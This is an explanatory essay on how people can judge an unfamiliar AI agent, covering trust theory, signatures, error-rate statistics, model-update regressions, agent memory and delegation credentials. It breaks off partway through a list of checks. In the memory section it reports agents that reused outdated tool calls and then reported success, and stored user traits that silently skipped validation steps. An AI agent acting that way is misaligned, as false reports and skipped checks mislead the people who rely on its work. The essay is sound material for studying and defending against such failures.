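# How to trust an AI agent you have no history with

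## What it takes to trust an agent you have never dealt with

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools on someone's behalf, such as reading an invoice, comparing it with a delivery note, entering a payment or sending an order. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Companies first used agents on their own documents and code, but agents increasingly deal with outsiders. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report funded by the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) expect an organisation's agents to meet both known and unknown counterparties. A relying party is anyone who must decide whether to rely on an agent they have not dealt with before. People usually make that kind of decision after working together for a while, but a relying party has not had that chance.

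Suppose Ana, who does the accounts at a small company, has used an invoice agent for a year. It has handled 200 invoices for her and made 2 errors. Ana is the earlier user, the person whose dealings with the agent built the trust in question. She goes on leave and nobody can reach her. Her colleague Ben takes over the agent, and a supplier that has never dealt with it receives an order from it for $1,200 of goods, with payment due after delivery. The company is the principal. Ben and the supplier are both relying parties, but Ben can open the agent's settings, read its instructions and ask whoever installed it, while the supplier has only the message it received.

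Reid and colleagues classify deployments by how much governance the parties share. They devised the scheme for agents that deal with other agents, but it also fits the difference between Ben and the supplier. One organisation governs the whole system Ben works in and can change any part of it. The supplier may share a marketplace's rules with Ana's company, or it may share only the public internet.

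### Trust and trustworthiness

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trusting party is willing because it expects the other to do a particular thing that matters to it, whether or not it can monitor or control the other. By this definition, the supplier trusts the agent if it is willing to ship the goods and wait for its money because it expects the order to be genuine and correct.

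Being willing to take a risk is different from taking it, and people often cooperate without trust. Mayer and colleagues describe cases in which outside controls would punish deceit, nothing important is at stake, or the other party's own motives already lead it to do what one wants. A supplier that waits to receive the $1,200 before shipping is cooperating, but it is much less vulnerable. Predictability is also different from trust. Their example is a manager who always punishes whoever brings bad news, which makes nobody more willing to bring it. An agent that doubles every order is also predictable, but that doesn't make anyone more willing to rely on it.

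The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the trusted party. Whether the agent is trustworthy therefore doesn't depend on what the supplier thinks. The entry also distinguishes justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, where the trusted party really is trustworthy. Ben and the supplier can only work on the evidence, and even good evidence sometimes points to the wrong party, so the supplier's trust may be justified without being well-grounded.

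The same entry treats trust as a three-part relation in which A trusts B to do X. Ana trusted the agent to handle invoices. The supplier needs to trust it to place an order, which is a different task, and the agent's year of handling Ana's invoices doesn't guarantee that it can be trusted with orders.

Some of what looks like trust in an agent has little to do with the agent. Mayer and colleagues hold that people differ in a stable propensity to trust, which affects how much they trust a party before they have any information about it. If one supplier ships at once and another refuses, the difference may lie entirely in the suppliers. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes how trustworthy a system is from how trustworthy it seems, since people form impressions from thin cues that may not match the system's real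 qualities. It also cites a cross-cultural preprint whose participants reported trusting AI moral advisers less than human ones but revised their judgements about equally on the advice of either. Ana's continued use of the agent is therefore weak evidence even of what she thought of it.

Some philosophers deny that anyone can trust an AI system. They argue that trust requires a trustee with motives such as goodwill or a sense of obligation, which software lacks, so we can only rely on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an alarm clock, which may disappoint us when it breaks but has not betrayed us. Everett and colleagues answer that people treat AI systems as things they can trust whether or not the philosophers are right. They cite another preprint in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

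That answer concerns how people talk and think, and doesn't resolve the philosophical objection. But the objection makes little difference to the supplier, which stands to lose $1,200 of goods whether we call its attitude trust or reliance. If the supplier has anyone to feel betrayed by, it is the company that sent the agent. "Trust" in an agent can therefore mean willingness to be vulnerable to what the agent does, without assuming anything about its motives.

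### What Ana's trust was attached to

Ana dealt with one agent under one name, but several parts produced the behaviour she came to trust. Reid and colleagues describe a current agent as a large language model, which does the planning, inside two layers of ordinary software. One layer, the harness, runs a loop: the model proposes a step, the harness turns it into an action, and the result goes back to the model as new input. The other layer, the scaffold, gives the model its tools and often a memory. The model, instructions, tools, memory and surrounding software make up the agent's configuration, which determines how it behaves.

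Any of these parts can change while the name stays the same. The vendor may replace the model overnight. Ben may reword an instruction he finds clumsy, and Reid and colleagues note that language models are sensitive to small changes in wording. Memory is a subtler case. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, expect future agents to recall a user's history and preferences over long periods and to adapt to them. Such an agent would come to Ben already adapted to Ana's habits, such as which suppliers she queries and which she approves without question. If Ben clears its memory, he will be using a different agent from the one Ana used.

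### Three responses to Ana's absence

Ben and the supplier can try to transfer Ana's trust. Ben finds her list of 200 invoices and reasons that if the agent is good enough for Ana, it is good enough for him. The supplier doesn't have a list like that, but it might accept a reference from another business that has dealt with the agent.

They can instead directly check what authority the agent has, what software it runs and how it does on a test. They then don't need Ana's opinion, so her absence doesn't matter.

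Or they can replace some or all of the trust with institutions or limits. The supplier asks for payment in advance, or ships because a court would enforce the debt. Ben holds every payment above $100 until he approves it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, past a certain point, the more we monitor and constrain people, the less we are trusting them. That is not a problem for Ben, because he wants the invoices paid correctly and does not need a relationship with the agent.

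The sociologist Lynne Zucker drew an older version of this division in 1986, in a study of the American economy between 1840 and 1920. Möllering (2005), in *Understanding Trust from the Perspective of Sociological Neoinstitutionalism*, sets out her three sources of trust:

- Past dealings. Trust grows out of exchanges between particular parties, which they know at first hand or by reputation.
- Shared characteristics. People expect common understandings from those who resemble them in family background, ethnicity or sex.
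- Institutions. Formal structures such as professional membership, banking and legal regulation give strangers the same expectations of one another.

Zucker's account matches the first and third responses closely and the second only loosely. Ana's trust came from past dealings, and according to Zucker, trust built that way does not extend beyond the relationship that produced it. That would keep Ben from relying on Ana's experience, but Zucker was writing about people. Unlike someone who inherits a colleague's business contact, Ben may be able to run the same configuration that Ana ran. Trust based on shared characteristics is the closest match to direct checking, because both rely on stable features of the other party. But inferring those features from a resemblance is much weaker than inspecting them, since two agents may run the same model under quite different instructions.

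Zucker thought institutions were the source of trust that modern economies had come to need most, and they suit the supplier's situation. In *Trust and Institutions*, Bachmann and Inkpen (2007) argue that institutions matter especially at the start of a relationship and when trust has to form quickly. In their account, contract law supports trust mainly when nobody invokes it. Both sides know vaguely that sanctions exist, so each can predict roughly how the other will behave. A supplier that has to sue has already lost much of this benefit, and the mechanism fails if the parties know that nobody can enforce the contract.

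Institutions also need to be trusted. Möllering, following the organisation theorist Jörg Sydow, points out that a supplier that ships because the courts are reliable is trusting the courts. Other sociologists have worried that each guardian of trust then needs another guardian, without end. Möllering replies that trusting always involves a choice between accepting the assurance one has and looking for more, and that at some point people stop looking. How soon they should stop presumably depends on the case. Zucker later took up that question with co-authors in *Interorganizational trust production contingent on product and performance uncertainty* (Schilke, Wiedenfels and colleagues, 2017), which proposed that different degrees of uncertainty call for different bases of trust.

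### Six separate questions

"Can I trust this agent?" is too broad a question for the supplier to investigate. It includes at least six narrower questions, each with its own kind of evidence. The table assumes a favourable answer to each, and the last column gives something that could still be wrong.

| Question | A favourable answer | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Who sent the agent? | Ana's company did. | The company never allowed it to buy anything. |
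| What may it do? | It may order goods worth up to $2,000. | Someone has tampered with the software that holds this permission. |
| What is running? | The software is the version that the company approved. | The approved version often misreads quantities. |
| How well does it perform? | It got 99 of 100 test orders right. | This order is one that it gets wrong. |
| What did it do? | A record shows that it placed this order on Tuesday. | The order was a mistake, and the company refuses to pay. |
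| Who pays for a mistake? | The company has agreed to cover wrong orders. | The agent may be as error-prone as before. |

Good performance also doesn't show that an agent is authorized. A thief could use the company's stolen account to run an excellent purchasing agent with a perfect test score, but the agent would have no authority to act for the company.

People who build identity systems for agents have begun to make some of these distinctions. In July, ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, announced a group to develop frameworks for trust and identity among people and agents. It separates identity (who is acting) from trustworthiness (whether that actor is reliable). The group has yet to produce its frameworks and plans to hold its first meeting in November 2026. Biometric Update's *Entrust launches AI agent trust program as ITU develops identity frameworks*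 describes a programme from the company Entrust that deals with whom an agent represents, what it may do and how others can verify its actions. A supplier with good answers to all three would still not know how often the agent gets an order wrong, or who bears the loss when it does.

### Hashes, signatures and key certificates

Much of the evidence on these questions reaches a relying party as a file, which anyone can edit or put another company's name on. Three cryptographic tools deal with that problem.

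A hash is a short string of fixed length that a program computes from a message or file of any length. The same input always gives the same hash. With a good hash function, changing a single comma gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second input with the same hash. Two people can compare hashes to tell whether they hold the same file without reading it through. A hash doesn't show who wrote the file, since anyone can compute it.

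A digital signature adds that information. The signer has a pair of matching keys, which are essentially large numbers. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to make signatures. Everyone else gets the public key, which can only check them.

The supplier's order shows how this works, with numbers far too small for real use. The message is the amount, 1,200, and the toy hash is the remainder after dividing it by 23, which is 4. The company's private key is 7 and its public key is 3, and calculations with either key keep only the remainder after dividing by 33.

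1. To sign, the company raises the hash to the power of its private key: 4 to the 7th power is 16,384. Dividing by 33 leaves 16, and that is the signature. The company sends the order with the number 16 attached.
2. To check, the supplier raises the signature to the power of the public key: 16 cubed is 4,096. Dividing by 33 leaves 4.
3. The supplier computes the hash of the order that it received. For 1,200 this is also 4, so the signature fits.

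If someone alters the order to $12,000 on the way, its hash becomes 17, but the signature still yields 4, so the supplier knows something is wrong.

This toy version uses the arithmetic of RSA, a widely used signature method, without the safeguards that real systems add. It is easy to defeat. An order for $1,223 also has the hash 4 and would pass, and anyone can work out the private key from the numbers 3 and 33. Real hash functions have so many possible outputs that finding two inputs with the same hash is impractical, and real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long.

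A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this message, but not who that someone is. The supplier may have received the public key in the same email as the order, and a fraudster can make a pair of keys in a second and call them the company's.

A key certificate fills this gap with a signed statement that a key belongs to a named party. An organisation called a certificate authority checks that the applicant is Ana's company, lists the company's name and public key in the certificate, and signs it with its own private key. The supplier checks that signature with the authority's public key, which it must already have from a source it trusts. Web browsers check a bank's website the same way, using a list of authorities that comes with the browser or the operating system.

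The supplier now has to trust that the authority checked properly and that the company kept its private key secret, because a thief with a copy can produce valid signatures. The certificate also covers only the link between a name and a key. A company with a valid certificate can still send out an agent that orders ten times what the company wanted, with a valid signature on every order.

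## Taking over an agent from someone who trusted it

Ben starts with Ana's record of 200 invoices and 2 errors, which the supplier doesn't have. The observed error rate is 1%, but a worse agent could have had a lucky year. To allow for luck, Ben can work out how high the true error rate could be before a record this good became unlikely. An agent that gets 3.1% of invoices wrong on average has only a 5% chance of making 2 or fewer errors in 200. Statisticians call 3.1% the one-sided 95% upper bound on the error rate.

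The calculation assumes that every invoice had the same chance of error and that Ben's invoices will have it too. That is reasonable only if the configuration and the kind of task stay the same. It also assumes that Ana counted all of the agent's errors.

### What the count leaves out

Suppose 180 of Ana's invoices were routine, 20 were in foreign currencies, and both errors were among the 20. The agent then got 10% of the foreign-currency invoices wrong, and because there were so few of them, the upper bound on that error rate is about 28%. If half of Ben's invoices are in foreign currencies, he should expect the same agent to get around 5% of all his invoices wrong.

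The agent's record also depends on work by Ana that it doesn't show. Perhaps the agent misread 10 of 200 invoices, and she noticed and fixed 8 of them before they reached the accounts. If she counted only the errors that got through, she would report 2, although the agent's error rate was 5%. Ben will get that 5% rate if he approves whatever the agent proposes. Ana may also have kept awkward invoices away from the agent, or learned to word her requests in a way that worked. Any errors that nobody noticed are missing from her count too.

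The date of the last change to an agent can matter more than the length of its record. If the vendor replaced the model 20 invoices before Ana went on leave, only those 20 are direct evidence about the agent Ben has now. Even if the agent got all 20 right, the upper bound on its error rate is still about 14%. The other 180 are evidence about a similar agent, and their value depends on how much an update usually changes the agent's behavior.

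### How much an update changes

Researchers have studied this since at least 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which looked at a few commercial models. More recent work covers many more versions. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) gave successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama models the same instructions for grading, from 0 to 3, how well a passage answers a search query. They then counted regressions, cases where the older version matched the human grade and the newer one did not.

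With the simpler of their two prompts, Yu and colleagues found a regression rate of 2.3% in the update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, and 28.0% in the update from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini. They describe the 28.0% as a share of the older model's correct grades, but their accuracy figures fit only if it is a share of all grades. Accuracy fell by 20 to 22 percentage points in the GPT update, and losing 28% of the correct grades would lower it by 17 points at most. The update therefore did more damage than their description suggests.

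An update that improves average accuracy can still cause new errors. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was more accurate than version 3.1, yet it got 5.7% of cases wrong that the older version had got right. The instructions matter too. With a more elaborate prompt that had the model answer a fixed list of questions about each passage before grading it, the switch to GPT-5 Mini raised accuracy on both test sets. So Ben can't judge the update just by looking up whether the new model is better in general, because the answer may depend on the instructions Ana wrote.

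These percentages don't carry over to invoices, because grading passages is a different job and most of these models matched the human grade only about half the time. But even the smallest, 2.3%, would matter to Ben, because an update that caused new errors on that share of invoices would add more than twice as many errors as Ana saw in a year.

Another measure covers only the cases that the old version got right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, use the term "negative flip" for an answer that was right before an update and wrong after it. The negative flip rate is the probability that the new version is wrong, given that the old one was right. If the updated agent failed 6 of the 198 invoices that it once handled correctly, the rate would be about 3%. They studied small open models from 2023 to 2025, and every update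 raised average accuracy across their tasks. But on one set of programming problems, the new versions each failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 problems that the old versions had solved.

Sheng and Lu mainly wanted to know whether flips can be predicted. They tested the new model's confidence in its answer and several measures of how far the two versions disagree. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simple arithmetic, while the disagreement measures helped more often on harder mathematics and code. Many of these signals require access to a model's internal workings, which commercial vendors don't usually give. Ben can't expect the agent to flag the invoices it gets wrong after an update, so he has to run some invoices and check the results.

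Ben may not even know that an update has happened. In interviews for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), developers of software-engineering agents described instability that came from someone else updating the underlying model, when they had changed nothing themselves. In a manual check of several Claude models reported in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper suggests that the vendor silently changed its infrastructure, but ordinary randomness could also explain a single failure. Ben would have the same difficulty telling the two apart.

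The measurements show that some updates change little and others change a great deal, and Ben can't tell from the version number which kind he has. Some critics go further and argue that agents lack the continuity that any reputation requires, but the measurements don't support a claim that broad.

### Memory built around Ana

An agent can also get worse at its job while its model stays the same. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when an agent's tools change without notice, as when an accounting program starts to expect amounts in cents instead of dollars. Agents with stored experience of the old tool failed on most tasks, while agents new to the task mostly succeeded. The experienced agents copied the call that had worked before, even when the tool's current description showed the change, and then reported success. The problem grew with experience, and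 announcing the update barely helped.

On that evidence, a year with Ana could make the agent less reliable than a new one. But Xu and colleagues also found that when the documentation was incomplete, experience made agents succeed. If Ana's agent has learned that one supplier puts the delivery date where others put the invoice date, and nobody wrote that down, clearing its memory will bring the error back.

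Memory also makes agents more likely to agree with the person they remember. Researchers call this sycophancy when it makes answers less accurate. *PersistBench* (2026) defines memory-induced sycophancy as letting a user's stored beliefs or traits sway an answer that should be neutral and factual. In *Beyond Similarity* (2026), the average rate of sycophancy failures rose from 19.3% without memory to roughly 37.5% to 44.9% with it.

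False memories are one cause. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the effect to the step that condenses conversations into short notes. This step tends to keep the user's misconception and drop the correction. If Ana once said that a supplier never charges for delivery, and the agent showed her an invoice where it did, the note may include only her claim.

True memories can also do harm. In a preliminary experiment for *Memadapter* (2026), adding memories that were accurate and relevant to the task reduced accuracy from 96.0% to 77.3%. Of the answers that had been right without memory, 19.4% became wrong, and all of these wrong answers followed the retrieved memory. So Ben can't make the memory safe just by checking that each entry is true.

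Once an agent has rewritten a user's claim as guidance for itself, it may also reuse that guidance outside the area the claim was about, according to *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026). *Beyond Similarity* reports that stored traits, such as a liking for speed or a tolerance for risk, can silently change the settings an agent uses when it calls a tool, including validation and approval steps. This second effect matters more for an agent that handles money. If the agent remembers Ana as someone in a hurry, it might skip a check that Ben assumes is still there.

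Better memory software doesn't reliably solve this. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) compared memory systems with giving the model the full past conversation. One system raised the average accuracy of a small Qwen model but also raised the rate at which the model used outdated memories from 56.2% to 64.9%.

These results concern agents that work for the person whose memories they hold. Ben is probably worse off, because his agent would be agreeing with its previous user, who isn't there to notice.

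### Discounting Ana's word

So far Ben has taken Ana's figures as given, but he may doubt them, because she may have counted carelessly or been fond of the agent. Subjective logic, a method of reasoning about uncertain evidence developed by the computer scientist Audun Jøsang, has a rule for handling such doubt. It describes an opinion with three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. A fourth number, the base rate, is what one would expect before seeing any evidence about the case.

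To turn a record into an opinion, one divides the number of successes and the number of errors by the total number of cases plus 2. Ana has 198 successes and 2 errors, so her belief that the agent will handle an invoice correctly is 198/202, or 0.980, and her disbelief is 2/202, or 0.010. The remaining 2/202 is uncertainty. With a record of only five invoices, the uncertainty would be 2/7, or 0.286. Expected reliability is the belief plus the base rate times the uncertainty. At a base rate of 0.5, Ana's expected reliability is 0.980 + 0.5 × 0.010, or 98.5%.

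Ben also has an opinion of Ana as a reporter. Say his belief that she reports accurately is 0.8, his disbelief 0.05 and his uncertainty 0.15. The discounting rule passes her opinion through his:

- Ben's belief in the agent is 0.8 × 0.980 = 0.784.
- His disbelief is 0.8 × 0.010 = 0.008.
- His uncertainty is 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.010 = 0.208.

Ben's expected reliability for the agent is 0.784 + 0.5 × 0.208 = 0.888, or about 89%. His doubts about Ana have increased his uncertainty about the agent, but his disbelief is still under 1%. This is sensible because praise from a poor reporter isn't evidence that the agent is either good or bad. The 11% shortfall mostly reflects how little Ben knows so far, rather than a forecast that 11 invoices in 100 will go wrong.

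Because so much of Ben's opinion is uncertainty, the base rate strongly affects the result. The table gives expected reliability at three base rates for Ana, Ben, and a supplier that has a reference from a business it hardly knows. The supplier's belief in that business as a reporter is 0.2, its disbelief is 0.05, and its uncertainty is 0.75. The reference reports the same record as Ana's.

| Who is judging | Base rate 0.1 | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.9 |
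|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, from her own record | 98.1% | 98.5% | 98.9% |
| Ben, through Ana | 80.5% | 88.8% | 97.1% |
| Supplier, through a weak reference | 27.6% | 59.7% | 91.8% |

Ana's figure moves by less than one percentage point, Ben's by almost 17 and the supplier's by 64. A base rate of 0.5 is conventional when one knows nothing about a question with two possible answers, but Ben knows that a company is unlikely to keep an invoice agent that gets half of its invoices wrong, so 0.9 may be closer. The supplier has less reason to assume a high base rate, because its sender might be a fraud. Whichever rate the supplier chooses, its answer depends mainly on that assumption, and the reference adds little.

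The rule adjusts for how much Ben trusts Ana, but not for changes in the agent. If he trusted her completely, the rule would give him her 98.5% in full, even if the vendor had replaced the model that morning. He has to reduce her record to the part that still applies before using the formula. The 0.8 is also his own guess, so the decimals in the result make it look more exact than it is.

### How people pass trust on

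Jøsang's rule describes how Ben might reason, while *TIP* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023) tries to describe what people actually do. Its Trust Inference and Propagation model keeps two running totals for each person, one of good experience with a machine, α, and one of bad experience, β. Expected trust is α / (α + β).

After working with the machine directly, a person updates both totals:

- new α = α + s × (measured success)
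- new β = β + f × (measured failure)

The numbers s and f express how strongly that person reacts to success and failure. After hearing a teammate's trust rating, the person makes a different update:

- If the teammate's rating is higher than one's own, new α = α + ŝ × (trust in the teammate) × (the difference between the ratings).
- If it is lower, new β = β + f̂ × (trust in the teammate) × (the difference between the ratings).

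ŝ and f̂ measure how strongly the person reacts to second-hand news. Suppose Ben begins with α = 2 and β = 2, so his trust in the agent is 0.5. Ana tells him her trust in it is 0.98, he trusts her at 0.8, and his ŝ is 5. His α grows by 5 × 0.8 × (0.98 − 0.5) = 1.92, and his trust rises to 3.92/5.92, or 0.66. If he had more experience of his own, say α = 50 and β = 50, the same news would raise his trust only from 0.50 to 0.51.

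Both methods scale the report by Ben's trust in Ana, but this model doesn't account for how much evidence is behind the report. A rating of 0.98 counts the same after 5 invoices as after 200. And if Ana repeated her rating the next day without seeing another invoice, Ben's trust would rise again, from 0.66 to 0.72. People may well behave like that, but Ben should try not to.

To test the model, Guo and colleagues had 15 pairs of people search simulated sites for threats with two drones. One drone was right 90% of the time and the other 60%, but participants weren't told which was which. In each of 15 sessions, each person worked with one drone at 10 locations. They then rated their trust in that drone, told their partner the rating, and rated the drone the partner had used. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's fitting error (the root-mean-square difference between predicted and reported trust)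 was 0.057 for the better drone and 0.082 for the worse one. A version without second-hand experience had errors of 0.085 and 0.107.

So people seem to revise their trust on a partner's word. The size of the improvement is harder to interpret, because the full model has two more adjustable numbers for each person and drone, and both versions were scored on the same ratings they were fitted to, which favours the more flexible one. Guo and colleagues also assume that teammates report their trust truthfully. That was plausible in the experiment, where each pair earned a bonus for its joint performance, but it is less plausible when Ana chose the agent herself and would look foolish if it failed, or when the supplier's reference comes from a business that earns a commission.

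People also carry trust from one task to another. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2019) showed 32 people a household robot and a simulated self-driving car. The participants rated their trust on a 7-point scale before and after watching two demonstrations that either both succeeded or both failed. For the household robot, trust in an untested task differed from trust in the demonstrated one by 0.28 points on average when the tasks were of the same kind, and by 1.78 points when they weren't. Trust also moved more easily from hard tasks to easy ones than the other way. After people watched the car succeed, their trust in easier manoeuvres stayed within 1.25 points of their trust in what they had seen, compared with 2.43 points for harder ones. If Ben reasons the same way, he won't take 180 routine invoices as proof that the agent can handle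 foreign currencies.

But he may not reason like that. In *Trust Transfer in Robots between Task Environments*, Law, Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz (2024) had people work with a robot on a virtual spaceship and then judge it on ten tasks in a virtual warehouse. On average, those people trusted it no more than others who had never seen it work. They trusted it more only to fix broken equipment, perhaps because they had seen that it had a welder. In a second study, the robot made four mistakes during the introduction, and people's average trust in it for the warehouse tasks was still about the same. With fewer than 30 people in each group, the experiments could have missed a modest effect. A third study, with 52 people, helps explain the result. Trust rose with the similarity between tasks for 12 of them, fell for 23 and showed no pattern for 17. Law and colleagues conclude that transfer depends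 on the individual, so a company can't assume that whoever takes over an agent will draw the right lesson from its record.

Trust can even pass between different machines. Okuoka, Enami and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-device trust transfer*, showed 600 people a video of a self-driving car parking successfully. Afterwards, their trust in a second device rose, about as much for a drone as for a truck. In some versions, an animated character with a name and a voice operated the car and then moved to the second device. Slightly more of people's general trust carried over in these versions than when each device had its own character, but no more than when there was no character. Still, the result suggests that if the vendor changes the model but keeps the agent's name and manner, Ben may see it as the same agent, even though Ana's evidence covers only the earlier model.

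There is less evidence on how long such borrowed impressions last. *The Effects of Past Experience on Trust in Repeated Human-Agent Teamwork* (Hafızoğlu and Sen, 2018) had people play a cooperative game with a series of software partners. A good experience with one partner raised people's trust in the next, and a bad one lowered it. The paper also cites earlier work finding that the influence of past experience with technology faded over time. The influence of a colleague's recommendation might fade in the same way once Ben has his own experience, as the Trust Inference and Propagation model implies, but that is an extrapolation, since neither finding comes from a test of reputation.

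Early trust can also fall quickly. In *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues, 2024), 22 people searched a mock fire scene with two robots they had never met. The half who lost contact with the robots for three minutes ended up trusting them less than the other half did. Ben could rely on Ana too much, but he could also make the opposite mistake and abandon a good agent after one bad morning.

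### Handing the agent over

Ben can avoid both mistakes if he treats Ana's experience as a guide to what to check. Since nobody can reach her during her leave, she has to write it down before she goes. Her notes should cover what the bare count of 2 errors in 200 leaves out:

- The configuration: the version of the model, the instructions, the tools and the memory settings, with the date of every change she knows of. Ben can then see which invoices the present configuration handled.
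- Known failures: the original invoice, what the agent did with it, and the right answer.
- Corrections: every mistake she fixed before it reached the accounts, including the ones that had become too routine to mention.
- The task mix: how many invoices of each kind the agent handled, and which kinds she kept for herself.

If she left no notes, Ben can recover some of this. The agent's settings may include a history of changes. If the company kept the agent's drafts, he can compare them with the final entries in the accounts. Where they differ, someone probably corrected the draft.

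The agent's memory may contain things Ana never meant to share with a colleague, so it needs separate treatment. Over a year she may have mentioned her health, her pay or her opinion of a manager. None of that should pass to Ben, nor should her passwords, any permissions the company gave to her personally, or her preferences, such as how quickly she liked to approve things. Useful business facts can move into the agent's written instructions once Ben has checked them, with a date on each so he can tell when one is out of date. If the company may need the old memory in a dispute, it can keep a copy that neither Ben nor the agent can open in daily work.

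Reorganising the agent's memory without deleting anything isn't enough. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) tested a better-organised format that kept every memory. The format reduced the leakage of memories into unrelated subjects by only 8% on average, compared with giving the model all its memories unaltered.

Ben can then restart the agent in stages:

1. He removes its power to make payments and compares its configuration with Ana's notes. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a similar rule for changes of model version, under which the company suspends the agent at once and reinstates it only after it passes a new validation. A matching version number is not proof that the software is unchanged, which takes technical evidence of its own.
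2. He reruns old invoices whose right answers he knows, including Ana's failures and corrections. He does this once with the cleaned memory and once with none, to find out whether the memory helps. He also repeats each run several times, because an agent may answer differently on two tries with nothing changed. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) counts a difference between two models as drift only if it exceeds that ordinary variation.
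3. He compares the outcomes with those in Ana's records. *RADE* (2026) offers a simple statistic for this, which is the share of requests on which two versions choose a different outcome. If the agent approved, queried or escalated 50 old invoices and 4 outcomes differ from before, the drift is 8%, and Ben looks at those 4. Some of the changes may be improvements. The statistic also misses errors within an outcome, such as an invoice that both versions approved but the new one entered as $12,000 instead of $1,200, so he checks the amounts as well.
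4. He lets the agent draft entries for new invoices and approves each one himself. He writes down every error before he fixes it, so that his record, unlike Ana's, separates the agent's work from his own. On some invoices he works out the answer before he looks at the draft, since it is easy to agree with a number that is already on the screen.
5. He stops checking every invoice for one kind at a time, starting with the kind that has the best record under his own supervision. Foreign-currency invoices stay under review until the agent has handled enough of them, however well it does on the rest.

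If the model, the instructions or a tool changes, Ben goes back to the first step. Ana should do the same when she returns, because the agent will have spent weeks adapting to Ben.

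## Checking who sent the agent and what it may do

Suppose the $1,200 order reached the supplier through an online marketplace, from an account in the name of Ana's company. Whoever placed it used the right password. Ana gave that password to the agent so that it could order for her, but Ben or a thief may have found it in the agent's settings. The supplier therefore can't tell from the password who is behind the order.

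Programs often use an API key instead, a secret string sent with every request, but it has the same weakness. NIST, the US standards institute, warned about both habits in an August 2026 blog post. According to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese account of the post, sharing your login details with an agent makes it hard to tell who carried out a transaction. Long-lived keys can also end up in plain text in settings files and logs, and NIST adds that they are notorious for giving too much access. Cancelling a shared key to stop a thief also locks out everyone else who uses it.

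*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as having their own identity. Biometric Update's *Who verifies the verifier?* reports 46% for shared keys, from a survey of more than 1,600 technical leaders by the software company Gravitee. The two shared-key figures may come from the same survey.

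### The 80% spoofing figure

An impostor doesn't need a stolen key if the recipient accepts a name without proof. A program that visits a website identifies itself with a line of text called a user-agent string, and anyone can copy the one ChatGPT uses. Biometric Update repeats a claim that roughly 80% of sites let in agents with a false identity.

DataDome, which sells protection against bots, reports in *The AI Agent Identity Crisis* that it sent requests with a copy of ChatGPT's identifying string to 698,214 websites. Of those sites, 79.7% let the request through and 17.8% stopped it. The sites could have caught the fake by checking the sender's network address against those OpenAI publishes for the real agent.

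DataDome tested only whether websites would let a visitor in, and concluded that nearly 80% of them can't tell a real agent from an impostor. But a shop that shows its catalogue to everyone has little reason to check who is reading it. DataDome placed no orders and presented no credentials, so the figure doesn't show how many suppliers would accept a forged order. Still, in February 2026 DataDome counted 7.9 million requests on its own network that were falsely identified as coming from ChatGPT's agent.

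### What a delegation credential contains

A delegation credential is a signed statement of who authorised an agent, for which acts, within which limits and until when. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, build one from three tokens, which are small files that a recipient can verify:

- The user's ID token identifies a person. An identity provider, such as Google or a company's own login service, signs it.
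- The agent ID token identifies the agent. It can also describe what the agent can do and where it tends to fail.
- The delegation token links the two. The person signs it, and it can contain hashes of the other two tokens, so nobody can attach it to a different person or agent.

This design starts from a human user, but the supplier is dealing with a company. In a November 2026 webinar, the World Bank's Marie Eichholtzer listed what any grant of authority to an agent should record. Her list, reported in Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*, separates the principal from the grantor, the person who gives permission on the principal's behalf. The table combines her list with the design by South and colleagues.

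| Field | Entry for this order | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Ana's company, with its number in the business register | Shows who will owe the $1,200 |
| Grantor | Ana, acting alone | Shows whose power to authorise purchases the supplier has to check |
| Agent | An identifier and a public key | Lets the supplier test whether the sender is this agent |
| Permitted acts | Ordering office supplies | Rules out other acts, such as changing bank details |
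| Limits | $2,000 per order, including tax | Caps each order |
| Expiry | 30 November 2026 | Ends the permission even if nobody does anything |
| Further delegation | To one other agent | Shows whether the agent may pass its permission on |
| Revocation address | A web page where the company lists withdrawn credentials | Lets the supplier check that the permission still stands |
| Signature | Made with Ana's private key | Reveals any change to the other fields |

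It is easy to forget to check the grantor's own authority. Ana's signature shows that she approved the credential, but she might not be allowed to commit the company's money. The supplier needs separate evidence that she is, such as a statement signed by the company or an entry in an official register. Eichholtzer gave a weak rating to existing proof that someone is allowed to represent a company, because it often relies on administrative records alone.

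### Checking the $1,200 order

The order arrives on 10 November with the credential attached. The supplier's software makes six checks:

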